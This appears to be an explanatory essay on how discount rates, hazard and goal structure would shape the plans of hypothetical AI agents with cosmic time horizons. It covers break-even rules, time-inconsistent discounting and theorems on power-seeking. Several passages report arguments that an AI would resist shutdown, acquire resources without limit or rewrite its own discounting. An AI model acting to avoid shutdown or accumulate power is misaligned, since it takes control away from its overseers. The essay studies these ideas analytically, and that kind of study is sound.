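# Discount rates and slow, costly plans in AI agents with very long time horizons

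## The question and the ideas it rests on

An agent's discount rate is the rate at which the weight it gives a benefit falls with each year of delay. Governments use discount rates to compare costs today with gains decades away. Researchers who think about advanced artificial intelligence have reason to look much further ahead, because an AI system need not age, can copy itself, and could in principle control the energy of whole stars for billions of years. No such system exists, so claims about its choices rest on physics, experiments on far smaller systems, and reasoning about idealised agents.

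An agent that controls one star system could use the star's energy now to make whatever it wants, such as mathematical proofs, paperclips or simulated lives. Or it could put most of that energy, for a very long time, into a project that yields nothing at first, such as sending probes to other galaxies, rebuilding the star so that it burns more slowly, or storing fuel for a colder era. The return might come in a million years, or in a trillion.

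### Thrift, delay and up-front cost

Whether an AI is "patient" or "efficient" involves at least three questions, which can have different answers: whether it would be thrifty with energy, whether it would accept delay, and whether it would commit large resources up front. An agent that wants results this century has good reason to run efficient computers but no reason to wait. An agent that leaves a gas giant's hydrogen untouched for a billion years accepts an enormous delay but uses few resources beyond those needed to guard it. An agent that takes a planet apart to build solar collectors, and has them working within decades, commits large resources up front for a quick return.

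Early writing on AI motivation already predicted both efficiency and rapid expansion. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems would expand rapidly through space. He also argued that they would seek efficiency to the point of using reversible computation (which avoids erasing information, and so can avoid the heat that erasure releases) and adiabatic physical action (moving things gently enough that little energy turns into waste heat). In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argued that a system benefits from acquiring resources sooner because it can use them for longer and can keep others from taking them. An efficiency improvement takes resources once but saves them for the rest of the system's life, so it is also worth more the earlier it is made.

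On this account, saving resources is mostly a reason to act quickly, but saving energy sometimes takes time. Adiabatic action uses less energy because it is slow, and an agent with a high discount rate would give up part of that saving to have the result earlier. Omohundro's 2013 argument contains no discount rate, so it can't be used to calculate how much of the saving the agent would give up.

### What a discount rate does to distant benefits

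Standard exponential discounting gives a benefit *t* years away the weight e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. At 1% a year, the weight halves every 69 years and is about 4×10⁻⁴⁴ after 10,000 years. At one part in a billion a year, it halves about every 690 million years. The table applies the same formula to four rates.

| Discount rate per year | Weight halves in | Weight after 10,000 years | After a million years | After a trillion years |
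|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 4×10⁻⁴⁴ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | effectively zero |
| One in a million | 690,000 years | 0.99 | 0.37 | effectively zero |
| One in a billion | 690 million years | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 5×10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| One in a trillion | 690 billion years | almost 1 | 0.999999 | 0.37 |

A discount rate too small to matter over a million years can therefore rule out a plan that takes a trillion. The agent's effective horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards still matter to it, is about 1/ρ years. At a rate of 1% the horizon is a century, so the agent would value a saving of one joule a year, for ever, at about 100 joules today.

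Researchers who train AI systems on rewards usually use a discount factor instead, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The effective horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight. Whether that makes the system short-sighted depends on the length of a step, since 100 steps may be 100 seconds or 100 years.

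### Why an agent would discount at all

An agent may discount because of pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1983) argued in *Energy policy and the further future* that remoteness in time has no moral importance of its own. It only tends to accompany things that do matter, such as lower probability and lost opportunities, and Parfit wanted people to count those directly. He was writing about what human societies ought to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning what an agent wants for its own sake. If he is right, an AI's goal could contain any pure time preference. Bostrom borrowed Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and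 who may be irrational but need not be bad at planning.

A capable agent would also be unlikely to correct its own impatience. Bostrom argued that an agent normally has reason to keep its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would do less to achieve the present ones. By that reasoning, an agent that cares mainly about the next century would serve its current goals less well if it made itself care about the next billion years.

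Suppose an agent has no pure time preference but faces a constant yearly chance λ, its hazard rate, that something destroys, replaces or overtakes it. If it must survive to collect a benefit t years away, the benefit's expected value is multiplied by e^(−λt), just as it would be under a discount rate of λ. But the agent can lower λ by hardening its machines, keeping spare copies and spreading them over distant places, all of which Omohundro expected it to do. Hazard can also change over time. If a project's only serious danger lies in its first century, it is about as likely to pay off in a trillion years as in a million, so a fixed yearly discount would be wrong. Parfit objected to discounting for risk on much the same ground, arguing that the adjustment should depend on an event's probability rather than its date.

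The remaining source is opportunity cost, which is what the resources tied up in a plan would have yielded in their best other use. If the agent can reinvest at 1% a year, a joule now is worth more than a joule next year, even to an agent that is perfectly patient and safe. But such returns cannot last on this timescale. One kilogram growing at 1% a year would exceed the mass of the Milky Way after 10,000 years. Because nothing travels faster than light, an expanding agent's resources can grow only as a power of time, as Bostrom noted. If they grow with the volume of a sphere, the yearly growth rate falls to about three parts in a million after a million years of expansion and keeps falling. A very old agent would therefore lose much less by waiting than a young one, even if its values had not changed.

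### Instrumental convergence

If nobody knows an agent's goals, predictions about it have to rest on means that serve many different goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called tendencies to pursue such means "drives" and said that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example in the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has reason to resist being switched off. It also has reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

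Bostrom gave the idea its usual form and its name, instrumental convergence. His thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The values he listed are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

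Bostrom argued that an agent with mature technology could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including faster thought, a longer running time, backups and defences. Once it can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself, it needs only one successful launch, and the copies do the rest. Even a marginal benefit is then enough to justify the effort. He argued that even a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet would gain from distant matter, because it could build computers there to work out better uses of the planet, and ever stronger defences around it. He concluded that an extremely wide range of goals would lead a superintelligent singleton, an agent with no rival able to challenge it, to acquire resources without limit.

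This argument supports sending a probe largely because a probe takes few resources. It gives far less support to a project that would consume most of a star's output for a million years, because the benefit would then have to be large as well as general.

Bostrom considered discounting in two footnotes. In one, he allowed that a singleton with a very high discount rate might decline to develop a technology, because a high rate discourages investment. In the other, he asked whether exponential discounting must eventually stop an expansion whose gains grow only as a power of time, and answered no. The gain from a probe launched 100 million years from now has very little present value, but so does the cost of launching it. Discounting reduces both by the same proportion, apart from a constant factor.

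That constant factor deserves more than a footnote, because it includes the wait between spending resources on the probe and using what it finds. At 1% a year, a ten-year trip to a neighbouring star leaves about 90% of the value. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and the same rate over that wait leaves a fraction with more than 10,000 zeros after the decimal point. So an agent of this kind might fill the Milky Way star by star and never launch anything toward Andromeda. Bostrom's reply shows that a late date alone need not stop an expansion, but it leaves open whether every agent would cross every gap.

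Critics have disputed the inference from what would be useful to an agent to what it will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, one about what would help to achieve goals and one about what agents are likely to pursue. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he also values other things. He adds that even a sound argument that agents will pursue power does not establish how much of it they will pursue, or how much of everything else they will give up for it. This last point is central to slow, costly plans, because a reason to want more energy later does not determine how much output an agent would give up for it now.

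Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the claim that power serves most goals. He finds "an element of truth" in it, but shows that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and an unrivalled agent in command of a star is close to that case. But spending now and investing for later give such an agent power at different dates, and how it ranks those dates depends on its goal and its discount rate. Theorems about randomly chosen goals specify exactly how the ranking depends on the discount factor.

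The case for expecting thrift is stronger than the case for expecting either delay or up-front cost. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the online forum LessWrong, imagines four superintelligences. One makes paperclips, one makes diamonds, one keeps a single button pressed for as long as possible, and one builds a happy intergalactic civilisation. All of them would want to move matter and energy efficiently. The wider pattern has exceptions, such as an AI mentioned in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* whose final goal is to use as few resources as possible. It would be very thrifty but would have no reason to expand.

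### Linear and bounded goals

Much also depends on how an agent values each additional unit of resources. If its goal is linear, such as making as many paperclips as possible, the billionth star is worth as much as the first. If its goal is bounded, a finite amount of resources can bring it close to complete satisfaction. A similar idea appears in the economics of discounting, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves has surveyed. If people in the future will be richer, an extra unit of consumption may do them less good, which is a reason to discount it. This reason doesn't apply to an agent with a linear goal, but it can outweigh all the others for an agent with a bounded one.

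The two kinds of agent also treat risk differently. If both are offered a gamble with a 1% chance of multiplying their resources by 200 and a 99% chance of losing everything, the linear agent accepts because the gamble doubles its expected resources. A bounded agent that has already achieved 90% of what it could want refuses, since winning would add little and it would probably lose nearly all it has achieved.

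An agent with a bounded goal can still have a use for ever more resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check the count again and again, with each check adding a little less certainty than the last. Another check gains the agent very little, but the agent also gives up very little by checking, so if nothing better competes for its effort, it never has a reason to stop.

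### One discount rate, three different plans

Suppose three agents share a discount rate of one part in a billion a year, and each must choose among three plans for the same star. All figures here are invented. "Spend" produces 100 units of output evenly over 1,000 years, after which the agent shuts down. "Build" produces nothing for a million years, then 1,000 units over the next 1,000 years, after which the agent also shuts down. "Trickle" keeps the agent running at a bare minimum for a trillion years and produces 10 units in total. The first agent wants the greatest total output. The second wants to last as long as possible and measures value in years of operation. The third wants to reach a particular state soon, which takes 50 units of output. Each row of the table gives one agent's discounted value for each plan.

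| What the agent wants | Spend | Build | Trickle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total output (units) | 100 | **999** | 0.01 |
| To last as long as possible (years) | 1,000 | about 1 million | **1 billion** |
| To reach the state soon (1 = at once) | **0.9999995** | 0.9990 | 0 |

The agents are all equally patient, but they make completely different choices. Only the agent that wants output takes on the long project. The agent that wants to survive never builds anything. It delays for an extremely long time and does almost nothing.

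The third agent only weakly prefers "Spend" to "Build". The margin is about one part in a thousand, so if the million-year project raised the agent's chance of success by slightly more than that, the agent would build too. As with the 32-paperclip agent, a little extra certainty can justify a very long wait.

At a discount rate of 1% a year, most of the disagreement goes away. "Build" is then worthless to the agent that wants output, so it chooses "Spend". The agent that wants to reach its state soon also chooses "Spend". The agent that wants to last still prefers a longer life, but it values a trillion years of operation only about one part in 22,000 more than a thousand years.

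## Decision theory: how a discount rate decides between soon and later

An agent with a stock of energy can use all of it today, or spend part of it on a project that makes the rest go further. Suppose the project consumes a share k of the stock, delays use by T years, and multiplies the output from each remaining unit by M. If using everything now yields 1 unit of output, the project yields M(1−k) units, which the agent discounts by e^(−ρT). The agent does better with the project when

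M(1−k)e^(−ρT) > 1.

Taking logarithms and dividing by T gives the break-even discount rate, at which the two choices are worth exactly the same:

ρ* = ln[M(1−k)] / T.

A project that doubles output after 1,000 years, at negligible cost, has a break-even discount rate of ln 2 / 1,000, or about 0.07% a year. An agent with a lower rate should wait, and an agent with a higher one should use the energy now. The invented figures below show how the answer changes with cost, delay and payoff.

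| Share of stock consumed | Delay | Output multiplied by | Break-even rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| negligible | 1,000 years | 2 | 0.07% |
| 25% | 1,000 years | 2 | 0.04% |
| 50% | 1,000 years | 2 | zero |
| 50% | 1 million years | 1,000 | 6 in a million |
| 90% | 1 million years | 1,000 | 5 in a million |

A plan's cost matters most when its payoff is modest. If a plan uses up half the agent's stock and then doubles what is left, even a perfectly patient agent gains nothing. When the payoff is a thousandfold, raising the cost from half the stock to nine tenths lowers the break-even rate by only about a quarter. The length of the wait, T, has a much larger effect, because the break-even rate is inversely proportional to T but depends only logarithmically on the payoff M and the cost k. Ignoring cost, raising the payoff from tenfold to a thousandfold triples the break-even rate, while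 making the wait ten times longer cuts it to a tenth.

The rule assumes a linear goal, and it compares the project only with immediate use. If the agent could invest the stock elsewhere at a good return, the project would have to beat that return too.

A constant hazard rate λ adds to the discount rate ρ, so the agent should choose the project only if ρ + λ is below the break-even rate. A perfectly patient agent whose project faces a 0.1% chance of destruction each year would turn down the doubling, just as a perfectly safe agent with a discount rate of 0.1% would. Mintz-Woo (2019) describes the probability of survival as a principled basis for a discount rate, one that nobody has to infer from people's choices. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter 2011) similarly interprets the discount factor γ as fitting an agent that dies with probability 1−γ at each step and does not care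 what happens afterwards. An agent that wants paperclips to exist after its death should instead consider the hazard to its factories.

An agent can also use the rule to decide how much to spend on safety. Lowering the yearly hazard by Δ over T years is worth any share of the stock up to 1 − e^(−ΔT). On a million-year project, cutting the yearly hazard from two in a million to one in a million would justify spending up to 63% of the stock. Much of the resources committed up front to a very long plan could therefore go toward protecting it.

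### Plans that an agent will not carry out

Exponential discounting applies the same yearly rate however far in the future a benefit lies. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed the constant rate for simplicity. Strotz (1955) gave a stronger reason for it in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and can reconsider the plan at any time. The best plan at the outset makes the discounted benefit of one more unit equal at every date. Strotz asked whether the person would keep to that plan if nothing unexpected happened.

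Strotz found that people who weight future dates by how far away they are will generally not keep to their original plans. As time passes, every date gets closer and its weight changes. Only a constant discount rate keeps the relative weights of two future dates the same, so that someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 would decide the same way in 1957. Strotz called this the "harmony case". An agent is time-consistent if it never revises a plan merely because time has passed.

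Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people, gives a reward after a delay of t the weight 1/(1+κt), where a larger κ means less patience. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but reverse their preference a month later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. A κ of 0.2 per day produces this reversal. Tomorrow's $110 is worth $91.67 today, less than the immediate $100, but 30 days earlier the $110 is worth $15.28 and the $100 is worth $14.29.

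An agent of this sort could keep planning long projects without ever starting one. Let κ be 0.01 a year, and suppose a shipment of fuel will arrive in a million years. The agent can burn the fuel on arrival or run the project that doubles output after another 1,000 years. Today, the extra wait reduces the weight by about 0.1%, so the agent plans to run the project. When the fuel arrives, the same wait reduces the weight from 1 to 1/11. The doubled output is worth only 0.18 times the output the agent could have at once, so the agent burns the fuel.

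Strotz thought that someone who recognised this problem could either precommit, by removing later options or penalising them, or choose the best plan that the later self will actually follow. His epigraph, an example of precommitment, is the passage from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks to be tied fast and not released even if he begs. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* models a consumer who can precommit only partly, by holding an asset whose sale must start one period before the money arrives. An agent could do something similar with fuel by putting it on an orbit that returns in 1,000 years.

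A software agent might instead rewrite its own discounting to make it time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent is time-consistent if and only if its weights at each later age are its original weights, all multiplied by the same constant. The hyperbolic agent can meet this condition by attaching today's weights to calendar dates and keeping them. Its yearly discount rate then falls from 1% at the start to 0.1% after 900 years, and from about then on it would accept the 1,000-year doubling. The agent already wants its later selves to wait, so it has a reason to make them more patient, but this gives it no reason to wait today.

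It is less certain that a real system would go through with the rewrite. *AI prediction case study 5* examines Omohundro's claim that AI systems will turn themselves into consistent maximisers because inconsistent agents can be exploited. It points out that the underlying theorem does not directly imply this. Real agents can be only approximately rational, since calculating the expected value of every action takes too much computation.

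An agent that can neither bind nor rewrite itself has to treat its future selves as other players in a game. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can take a safe option that it values at 8, or continue toward an outcome worth 9. But its next self, which weights rewards differently, would instead choose something the present self values at only 5, so the rational choice is to take the 8. With an endless future, such games may have more than one solution. Krusell and Smith (2000), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, could not rule out that two identical individuals in the same situation would make different decisions. Knowing the discount function may therefore not be enough to predict what an inconsistent agent does if it expects to live forever.

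Planning a fixed number of steps ahead, as many game-playing programs do, can also make an agent inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent with a two-step horizon and a reward that it can collect only once. The reward is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At each step the agent prefers to collect one step later, so it never collects anything. A fixed final date avoids this problem, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses one for that reason. But an agent that gives no weight to anything after year 1,000 would accept almost any damage that begins in year 1,001.

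Slight inconsistency in an agent's discount weights is usually harmless. Lattimore and Hutter showed that the loss is at most the sum of a bound's terms for the changes in the weights from step to step, so rounding errors in an exponential schedule do little damage. They also constructed a case in which the loss grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Small, repeated changes in the weights could therefore matter for an agent that plans over billions of steps.

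### An agent that grows more patient with age

An agent can stay consistent with its earlier plans without a constant discount rate if each weight is tied to a fixed date in its life. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) analysed a schedule that gives the reward at step k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), which he called quadratic discounting. The weights from step k onward add up to 1/k, and those from step 2k onward add up to 1/(2k), so half of the remaining weight falls within the next k steps. The agent's effective horizon, the time that covers half of the remaining weight, therefore equals its age. At 100 years old it looks about a century ahead, and at a million years old about a million years ahead.

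Hutter liked this schedule because nobody has to pick a time scale in advance. He compared it to people, who at age k perhaps plan no more than k years ahead. An agent that discounts exponentially has the same horizon at every age, and for any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one.

For a quadratic agent whose age A is much longer than one step, the break-even rule is approximately M(1−k) > ((A+T)/A)². The agent would reject the 1,000-year doubling until it is about 2,400 years old, and accept it after that. The next table shows the same choice for agents with different discount schedules, and assumes the quadratic agent is newly built.

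| How the agent discounts | Fuel that arrives today | Fuel that arrives in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 1% a year | uses it at once | uses it at once |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.01 a year | uses it at once | plans to wait, then uses it at once |
| Hyperbolic, with today's weights fixed to dates | uses it at once | waits for the doubling |
| Quadratic | uses it at once | waits for the doubling |
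| None | waits for the doubling | waits for the doubling |

Under the quadratic schedule, an agent's choices depend heavily on when its clock started. If an old agent built a successor with its clock at zero, the successor would abandon the old agent's long projects, so the old agent would have good reason to pass on its own starting date.

### When tomorrow is always better

If the agent can choose how long to wait, the multiplier becomes a function of the waiting time T, and another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as the multiplier grows by a larger percentage that year than ρ + λ. If the multiplier grows with the cube of time, as the volume within reach of an expanding agent might, the agent should stop waiting at T = 3/(ρ+λ), which is three billion years if ρ + λ is one in a billion per year. If the multiplier instead grows by a fixed percentage every year, the agent should act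 immediately when that percentage is below ρ + λ and wait forever when it is above.

With no discounting and no hazard, any multiplier that keeps growing is a reason to wait longer. In Hutter's example, an agent receives nothing until it switches from one action to another, and switching at step k earns it a single reward of (k−1)/k. For any finite lifetime, the best time to switch is the last step. An infinite lifetime has no last step, so an agent that keeps waiting for a larger reward never switches and gets nothing.

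*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an earlier version under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". After √l consecutive days of work, an agent may take l days off, and it receives a reward for each day off. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. If it instead alternated two days of work with four days off, it would spend only two thirds of its life on holiday. But as the lifetime goes to infinity, the agent puts off its first holiday for ever and does nothing but work.

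In Hutter's switching problem, an agent that switches at step 1,000 earns 99.9% of the highest reward that any delay could bring, so it could settle for nearly the best. *The Doubling Box*, a thought experiment on LessWrong, removes that option. An immortal agent owns a sealed box of tokens whose contents double every day until it opens the box, and there is no limit on how much value the tokens can buy. Whatever day it chooses, the next day would have been twice as good. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar series of choices and stipulates that the amounts already include any discount for delay. A positive discount rate doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the amounts could still grow faster than the rate.

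In the theory of saving, the economist Potužák, citing Olson and Bailey, shows that under certain conditions a saver should consume almost nothing now and put off spending the rest of their income forever, because compound interest can increase later consumption without limit. According to Rendall's *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, Tjalling Koopmans called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Koopmans also found that when the future is open-ended, only some discount rates leave a planner with anything to maximise, according to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*.

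Some economists take the paradox as a reason to discount. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, replies that people who gave all generations equal weight could never get trapped in endless saving. He thinks their real problem is that they could not work out how much to save without knowing when the world will end. He considers discounting a defensible response, but only if combined with a rule against risking catastrophe.

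Physics may set the missing end date for an agent that plans over cosmic time scales. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilisations might aestivate, lying dormant until a colder universe lets them compute more with the same energy. They calculate that the universe approaches a lowest temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. After that, waiting brings no further gain from cooling, so at some point it becomes rational for the civilisations to start using their stock of energy. This limit applies only to gains from cooling, so an agent whose returns kept growing for some other reason would still have no best date to stop waiting.

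### Would a very advanced agent be patient?

Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect advanced civilisations to have very long horizons. A mature civilisation has probably reduced the risks to its existence and faces less uncertainty, so it has less reason to discount. Projects such as interstellar travel take so long that civilisations with high discount rates might never attempt them, which would leave only patient civilisations acting on the largest scales. Advanced civilisations have also mostly seen what there is to see, so they lose little by skipping the present era. Finally, discounting makes sense for the price of commodities but perhaps not for things valuable in themselves, such as wellbeing.

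The argument from safety requires an extraordinarily low hazard rate, λ. Sandberg and colleagues put the greatest possible gain from aestivation at a factor of about 10³⁰. By the break-even rule, a wait of 1.4 trillion years is worthwhile only if ρ + λ stays below about 5 in 100 billion a year. A civilisation with a yearly hazard of one in a billion would be far safer than anything in human experience, yet its chance of surviving that long would be about 10⁻⁶⁰⁸. Spare copies in distant places protect against local accidents, but not against a flaw that every copy shares or a rival that hunts them all. Anyone defending the full wait has to argue that λ falls toward zero over time, not merely that it is small.

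Selection is plausible as an account of which agents a distant observer would find in charge of large projects. It says less about an arbitrary AI system, and, as with Bostrom's probes, expanding one star at a time takes only enough patience for the longest single journey. (Economists have a related argument, in which patient agents end up with most of the wealth.)

Whether an agent has already seen everything of interest matters only if it values seeing new things. A paperclip maker that sleeps through the present era gives up the paperclips it could have made in that time, even if there is nothing new for it to see.

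The remaining argument is Parfit's ethical objection to counting people for less because they are born later. Because the discount compounds, a pure time preference of 5% a year makes one person today count for as much as 148 people a century from now, and as much as about 5×10²¹ people 1,000 years from now. If people in 1600 had applied the same rate, one of them would have counted for as much as nearly two billion people alive today, few of whom would agree that their date of birth made them matter so little.

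Not everyone accepts that the proper rate is zero. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, explores whether a generation may favour nearer generations out of partiality, as people favour close relatives, and answers some of Parfit's objections. Another defence is that a person may care less about the distant future because less of their present self will be around to enjoy it. *Rationality and Future Discounting* argues that the standard version of this defence justifies only a form of discounting that others could exploit. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) points out that the case for zero discounting fits experiences better than preferences. Pain at next year's dentist appointment will be as real as pain today, but someone may want a basketball team to win the title in 2022 and care much less about a later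 year.

An AI system's goal could include the date, as the basketball fan's does. Showing such a system that its time preference is arbitrary would not give it a reason to change unless its goal already made it responsive to ethical argument. Suppose an exponential agent with a discount rate of 1% could lower that rate to one in a million. Its patient successor would choose the 1,000-year doubling, which the present agent values at 2e^(−10), or about 0.00009, compared with 1 for using the energy now. By the present agent's standards, the change would destroy more than 99.99% of the value of its stock. A patient agent would also object to becoming impatient.

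There are exceptions. If a creator or trading partner gave more resources to patient systems, an impatient agent might change its rate to get them, provided it received enough immediately. An agent that discounts only because it expects danger would also become more patient if it learned that it was safe, but its final goal would not have changed. An agent's initial pure time preference depends on how the agent came to exist, and for systems trained by people, this is partly an empirical question.

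### Clock time and experienced time

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation running as software could slow its thinking or hibernate. A trillion years of dormancy might then feel like an instant, so a civilisation with some time preference could still find the wait worthwhile if it discounts by the time it experiences.

To add this to the break-even rule, suppose the agent discounts at a rate δ per year it experiences and faces a hazard λ per calendar year. If it experiences τ years during a wait of T calendar years, the project is worth M(1−k)e^(−δτ−λT). Complete dormancy makes τ zero, which removes δ from the calculation, but the hazard remains because an asteroid or a rival can do damage whether or not the agent is awake. An agent that discounts at 1% per experienced year could wait for the 1,000-year doubling if it stayed dormant throughout and the yearly hazard were below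 0.07%.

The same agent could be very impatient when awake. Suppose it thinks a million times faster than a person, so that one hour on the clock contains about 114 years of experience. At 1% per experienced year, a reward one hour away keeps only about a third of its weight. The agent would be reluctant to wait for a machine tool to finish a part, let alone supervise a thousand-year construction project. It might still carry out very long projects by setting simple machinery to work and switching itself off until the job was done, because it doesn't discount time it doesn't experience.

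An agent need not discount this way. If its goal concerns paperclips in the outside world, its discount weights may depend on calendar time, in which case time spent switched off would not change the value of a late paperclip. A system trained with a discount factor might discount either way, depending on whether steps are still counted while it is switched off. Its designers may never have considered the question, because the training runs contained no long pauses.

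Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilisation needs a good deal of internal coordination to stay dormant, because individuals differ in time preference. Any parts that must stay awake to guard the rest experience the whole wait. By the agent's reasoning, these should be simple machines that don't discount, because guards that discount would have a reason to use the fuel.

### Bounded goals and the value of safety

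The break-even rule treats twice the output as twice as good, which is wrong for an agent with a bounded goal. Suppose the agent wants one particular structure to exist, which takes 1 unit of output, and has no use for more. It can choose a fast, large plan that yields 1,000 units but has a 5% chance of total failure, or a small plan that takes 10,000 years longer, yields exactly 1 unit, and has a 1% chance of failure, not counting the risks of waiting.

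An agent with a linear goal compares 950 expected units with 0.99 and takes the large plan. Size doesn't affect the bounded agent's choice, so waiting can help it only by raising the chance of success. It compares a 95% chance of success with a 99% chance discounted for the delay, and chooses the slow plan if ρ + λ is below ln(0.99/0.95)/10,000, or about 4 in a million a year.

A bounded goal also limits how much an agent can gain by waiting. No plan can raise a 95% chance of success above 100%, so this agent's effective multiplier never exceeds about 1.05. On a million-year project, its break-even rate is at most 5 in 100 million a year, while a linear agent that expects a thousandfold gain while using negligible resources could accept a rate of 7 in a million. A bounded goal makes an agent prefer safe plans to large ones, but slow plans to fast ones only when both its time preference and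 the dangers of waiting are very small. If the hazard is higher, the bounded agent should build its structure promptly and then protect it.

Sandberg and colleagues describe a peaceful version in a footnote. A civilisation with a bounded goal might stay at home and wait for a colder era, when energy should go so much further that its local resources would be enough. They add that this is risky because more expansive civilisations may be around. The chance that one of them arrives is part of λ. Even if that chance were one in a trillion per year, the waiting civilisation would have only a 37% chance of remaining undisturbed for a trillion years.

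## Theorems about random goals: how patience changes what most goals recommend

We can apply the break-even rule only if we know what the agent wants. If we do not, we can still ask for how many of its possible goals each plan would be best, and whether the answer depends on how patient the agent is.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) works this out for Markov decision processes, the simplified worlds in which researchers usually study agents that learn from rewards. A Markov decision process has a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the state and the action determine the probability of each next state. A goal here is a reward function, which gives every state a number. At each step the agent collects the number for its current state, multiplied by γ for each step that has passed. An optimal policy for a goal is a rule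 for choosing actions that collects the highest expected total.

### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they write their measure of it in capitals. The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

V(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent gets regardless of what it does. The average is over all the goals the agent might have. The factor in front converts the total into roughly a reward per step, so POWER can be compared between patient and impatient agents.

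Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there permanently has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Neither figure depends on γ.

POWER can also fall as an agent becomes more patient. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can stay where it is for ever or step into a neighbouring state, but it must return immediately after each visit. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which drops from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is near 1. The forced return lowers POWER for a patient agent but doesn't affect one that looks only one step ahead.

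### What "most goals" means

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal in the average rewarded only being switched off, the switched-off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for results that do not depend on a particular set of goals. They take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for "most" goals if, whatever reward function they start from, it is true for at least as many reassignments as it is false for, so "most" can mean exactly half.

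One theorem by Turner and colleagues holds at every discount factor. Roughly, if the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many goals as the second. The copy has to match in timing as well as in number, which makes the condition hard to satisfy, as they acknowledge. A slow plan can't satisfy it. For example, five outcomes available only after ten steps don't contain a copy of two outcomes available immediately, because all five arrive later.

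The condition is much easier to meet at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Rewards collected on the way don't count, so only the states or cycles it could end up in matter. If one set of these contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the agent's remaining options, most goals make it optimal to end up in the larger set. Being switched off is a single end state, so when there are at least two others, most goals make it optimal to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If the player dies at once, only one final screen is possible, but a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own score.

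In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the earlier theorem. In a small example, they raised the guaranteed minimum share of reassignments that favour avoiding shutdown from one half to three quarters. They also showed that this guarantee grows with the number of symmetries in the environment, and suggested that perhaps only one goal in a million would favour Pac-Man's immediate death.

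It is less clear how much of this carries over to an agent that discounts slightly. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues did not prove a similar link for optimal policies and left that to future work. They conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

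Seeking POWER isn't always optimal for most goals, even at γ = 1. In another of their examples, one action gives the agent access to three places to settle, with a POWER of 3/4, and the other leads to two of the same three, with a POWER of 2/3. The action with more POWER is optimal for a third of goals. An agent that prefers either of the two shared places does better by going there directly than by going through the position with more POWER.

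### The two extremes of patience

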